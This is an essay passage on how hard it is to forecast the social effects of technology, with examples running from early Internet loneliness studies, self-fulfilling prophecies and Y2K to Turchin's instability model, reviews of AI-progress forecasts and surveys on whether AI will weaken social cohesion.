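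The study followed the same people over time and recorded their Internet use automatically, which most research on chatbots and loneliness still doesn't do. But the effects were small, and the study had no comparison group without Internet access.

Kraut and colleagues followed up with 208 of the participants about three years after they started, and reported in *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) that the harmful effects had largely disappeared. In a new sample of 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television, those who used the Internet more mostly did better. Extraverts gained the most, while introverts who used it heavily became lonelier.

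One possible explanation is that the participants had learned to use the Internet better. Another is that the Internet had improved as their friends and relatives joined it. Pittsburgh teenagers mostly met strangers online in 1995, but by 1999 many could send messages to people from school. If the second explanation is right, the first study correctly measured the Internet's effects on people at the time but was still a poor guide to its effects on them five years later.

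Kraut and colleagues had hoped to use the television buyers as a comparison group, but many of them went online during the study. AI researchers already face this problem, as Shen and Tamkin found when people in the group without AI kept using it. The longer an effect takes to appear, the fewer people are left who haven't adopted the technology and can serve as a comparison.

The 2002 result is a good precedent for the adaptation hypothesis, but it doesn't cover what came later. Social media and smartphones arrived soon afterwards, and researchers now disagree about whether they have harmed teenagers. Harmful effects can also appear late. Sousa's prediction about the piano looked wrong for nearly twenty years before piano sales collapsed.

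### When people act on a prediction

Predictions about society can affect whether they come true because the people they describe can hear them, whereas announcing an eclipse doesn't change its date. In a 1948 essay, the American sociologist Robert Merton described a financially sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is about to go under and rush to withdraw their money. Merton called this a *self-fulfilling prophecy*, a false description of a situation that leads people to act in ways that make it true.

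Forecasts about AI can be self-fulfilling. If enough professors follow Tsimerman and stop taking graduate students because of a forecast, the field will run short of young mathematicians however capable AI turns out to be, and the forecast will look accurate. The same is true of a firm that stops hiring junior programmers because it expects not to need them.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks such predictions are often meant to bring about what they describe. On the podcast episode *Beware the AI Prophets*, Véliz calls a prediction "a command disguised as a description". When an executive says that AI will do your job next year and your employer believes it, the employer buys the product and reorganises the company around it. In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026), Véliz advises people who hear such claims to ask who is making them, who gains if others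 believe them and what evidence supports them.

These are good questions to put to the head of a company about to sell shares. They weaken the erosion hypothesis less, because the law professors and sociologists who defend it have no product, except perhaps books, that would sell better if people lost faith in institutions. A forecaster's motive is a reason to look harder at the evidence, but it can't prove the forecast false.

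Predictions can defeat themselves too. Merton wrote about this in 1936, using the example of Karl Marx's prediction that wealth would become more concentrated and workers poorer. Socialists spread the idea, workers organised partly because of it, and collective bargaining slowed the trend Marx had described. On this reading, the trade unions that formed in industrial Britain support the adaptation hypothesis, but some of them might not have existed if people hadn't warned of something like erosion.

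Warnings are hard to judge when people act to prevent the harm. Before 2000, engineers warned that many computers would misread the new date, and companies and governments spent perhaps $300 billion or more on repairs. Very little went wrong on 1 January. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been exaggerated, because countries that had spent much less also had few problems. The sceptics had the better kind of evidence, because they could compare countries that had responded differently. Few such comparisons are possible for a warning about the cohesion of a whole society, since every rich country is hearing it at about the same time.

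David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes another difficulty for people who want to act on a warning. While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge gives the example of a British royal commission on the motor car in the first decade of the twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads. Nobody could yet foresee the suburbs, road deaths or smog, and by the time these were apparent, cities had grown up around the car.

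For skilled work, the period when people can still readily change course may last about as long as a career. A hospital could keep training doctors to read scans unaided while it employs people who know how, but the best evidence about whether it needed to would arrive after those people had retired. Collingridge didn't think better forecasting would solve this, so he recommended choices that are easy to reverse if they turn out to be wrong. That advice assumes that people will notice the mistake, but the loss of a skill that nobody uses is easy to miss.

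### How forecasters have done

Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, is one of the few people who have published a forecast about the stability of whole societies and then checked it. In a 2010 letter to the journal *Nature*, he predicted that the next decade would probably bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. Turchin and Korotayev (2020) judged the prediction accurate in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*.

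The model behind it computes a Political Stress Indicator by multiplying three quantities:

stress = hardship × competition among elites × weakness of the state

Hardship rises when wages fall behind output per person, when more people live in cities and when a larger share of the population is in its twenties. Competition among elites rises when more people want top positions than there are positions to fill. The weakness of the state is its debt relative to national income, multiplied by the share of people who distrust the government. Stress is the product of hardship, elite competition and state weakness, so it more than triples if each rises by half.

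The indicator was rising in 2010, even though protests and riots in the West had been declining for decades. Turchin and Korotayev later counted anti-government demonstrations and riots involving more than about 100 people, using an international database that ran to 2018. Both became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States after 2010, and Britain followed the same pattern. They add that Steven Pinker's well-known 2011 book argued that violence was in long-term decline, so Turchin was not just repeating a common view of the time.

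The prediction was good, but it supports the theory less than Turchin and Korotayev suggest. It was for "growing instability" with no amount specified, so almost any rise from a very low level would have fulfilled it. American unemployment was also close to 10% when the letter appeared, so a forecaster without a model might have expected trouble too. Instability rose in France, Italy and Spain at about the same time, although Turchin and Korotayev had full models only for the United States and Britain. They treat the similarity as further support, but it could equally be due to something the countries shared that the model leaves out, such as the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of smartphones.

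It is also hard to measure whether the forecast came true. Turchin and Korotayev checked their database against a second, independent count of American political violence, and the two agreed fairly well. But that comparison stops in 2010, so the evidence for the surge that made the forecast a success comes from one source. The forecaster also evaluated his own forecast. Most of the later unrest was peaceful, with about five American demonstrations for every riot, whereas riots outnumbered demonstrations in the late 1960s. It is debatable whether peaceful protest is a sign of weak cohesion, because people need some trust in one another to march together.

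Turchin and Korotayev say that ten years is about the shortest useful period for testing a theory of this kind, so checking ten forecasts one after another would take a century. They rely mostly on "retrodiction", testing the theory on historical crises that its inventors hadn't used to build it. Predictions about AI can't be tested this way because there are no historical AI crises. Turchin is more confident than most historians that societies follow regular patterns, but in *Human Unpredictability is Overrated* (2026) he agreed that very accurate predictions far into the future are implausible, because small differences at the start grow into large ones later.

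People who forecast the progress of AI itself get quicker feedback. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed about 18 months of predictions and found that most had been too cautious. Todd had guessed that AI would solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94% by September. In a survey from December 2024, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054, but it did so 28 years earlier.

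The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. Company leaders came closest, though they were slightly too optimistic. This casts some doubt on Véliz's advice, at least as applied to what AI can do, because the people with the most to gain from optimistic forecasts were also among the most accurate.

But Todd also reports that most forecasters had said AI would have no large effect on economic output or total employment by now, and they were right, even though they were badly wrong about AI itself over the same 18 months. Todd's scores are therefore evidence against assuming that experts underestimate everything and doubling every estimate of social damage to compensate. It would be just as hasty to assume that the social effects will stay small, because Todd's forecasts cover only a year or two and the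 weavers' decline took more than twenty years.

AI models may soon do much of the forecasting. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. In a summer tournament described in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems, but by so little that it could easily have been luck.

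This helps less than one might hope with a question about cohesion. Alexander points out that it's still unclear how well AI does on *conditional* questions, which ask what would happen if something else happened first, such as "If this country's firms hand most junior work to AI by 2030, will fewer people trust each other in 2040?" Suppose the firms do so and trust falls. Nobody can observe how much people would have trusted each other in 2040 if the firms hadn't, so nobody can check whether handing over the work caused the fall. Forecasters, human or artificial, improve by finding out quickly that they were wrong, and here they would wait 14 years for a partial answer.

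### What people expect

Because the effects are so hard to measure, surveys of what people expect often take the place of measurements. *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 69% of American adults think AI will weaken the bonds between people, 33% of them by a lot. Asked to choose between two statements, 64% agreed that AI will undermine our sense of purpose by replacing people in most tasks, while 36% agreed that it will let us find greater purpose by freeing us from routine ones.

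The 69% figure measures fear and is not evidence for the erosion hypothesis. The people who gave that answer know about their own friendships but very little about what everybody else's will be like in ten years. Their own experience was much better than their forecast. Most of those who used chatbots said the chatbots had helped them learn new things or prepare for difficult conversations with other people, although 39% felt they were growing too dependent on them. Similar gaps appear elsewhere, for example when people say that their own finances are fine but the country's economy is in trouble.

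Fear of losing social cohesion can help to bring the loss about. Someone who expects the neighbours to retreat into their screens has less reason to start a club with them. Merton's bank failed in a similar way, because depositors expected it to. If cohesion did fall over the next decade, it would be hard to tell how much of the fall came from AI and how much from people expecting cohesion to fall.

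The centre's other survey, *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the Age of AI* (2026), covered 386 technology experts. About 45% said that people would show little or no resilience once AI plays a much larger part in their lives. Experts know more than the public about what AI can do, but in Todd's scoring, AI researchers were 28 years off about mathematics, a subject far closer to their own work than friendship or trust.
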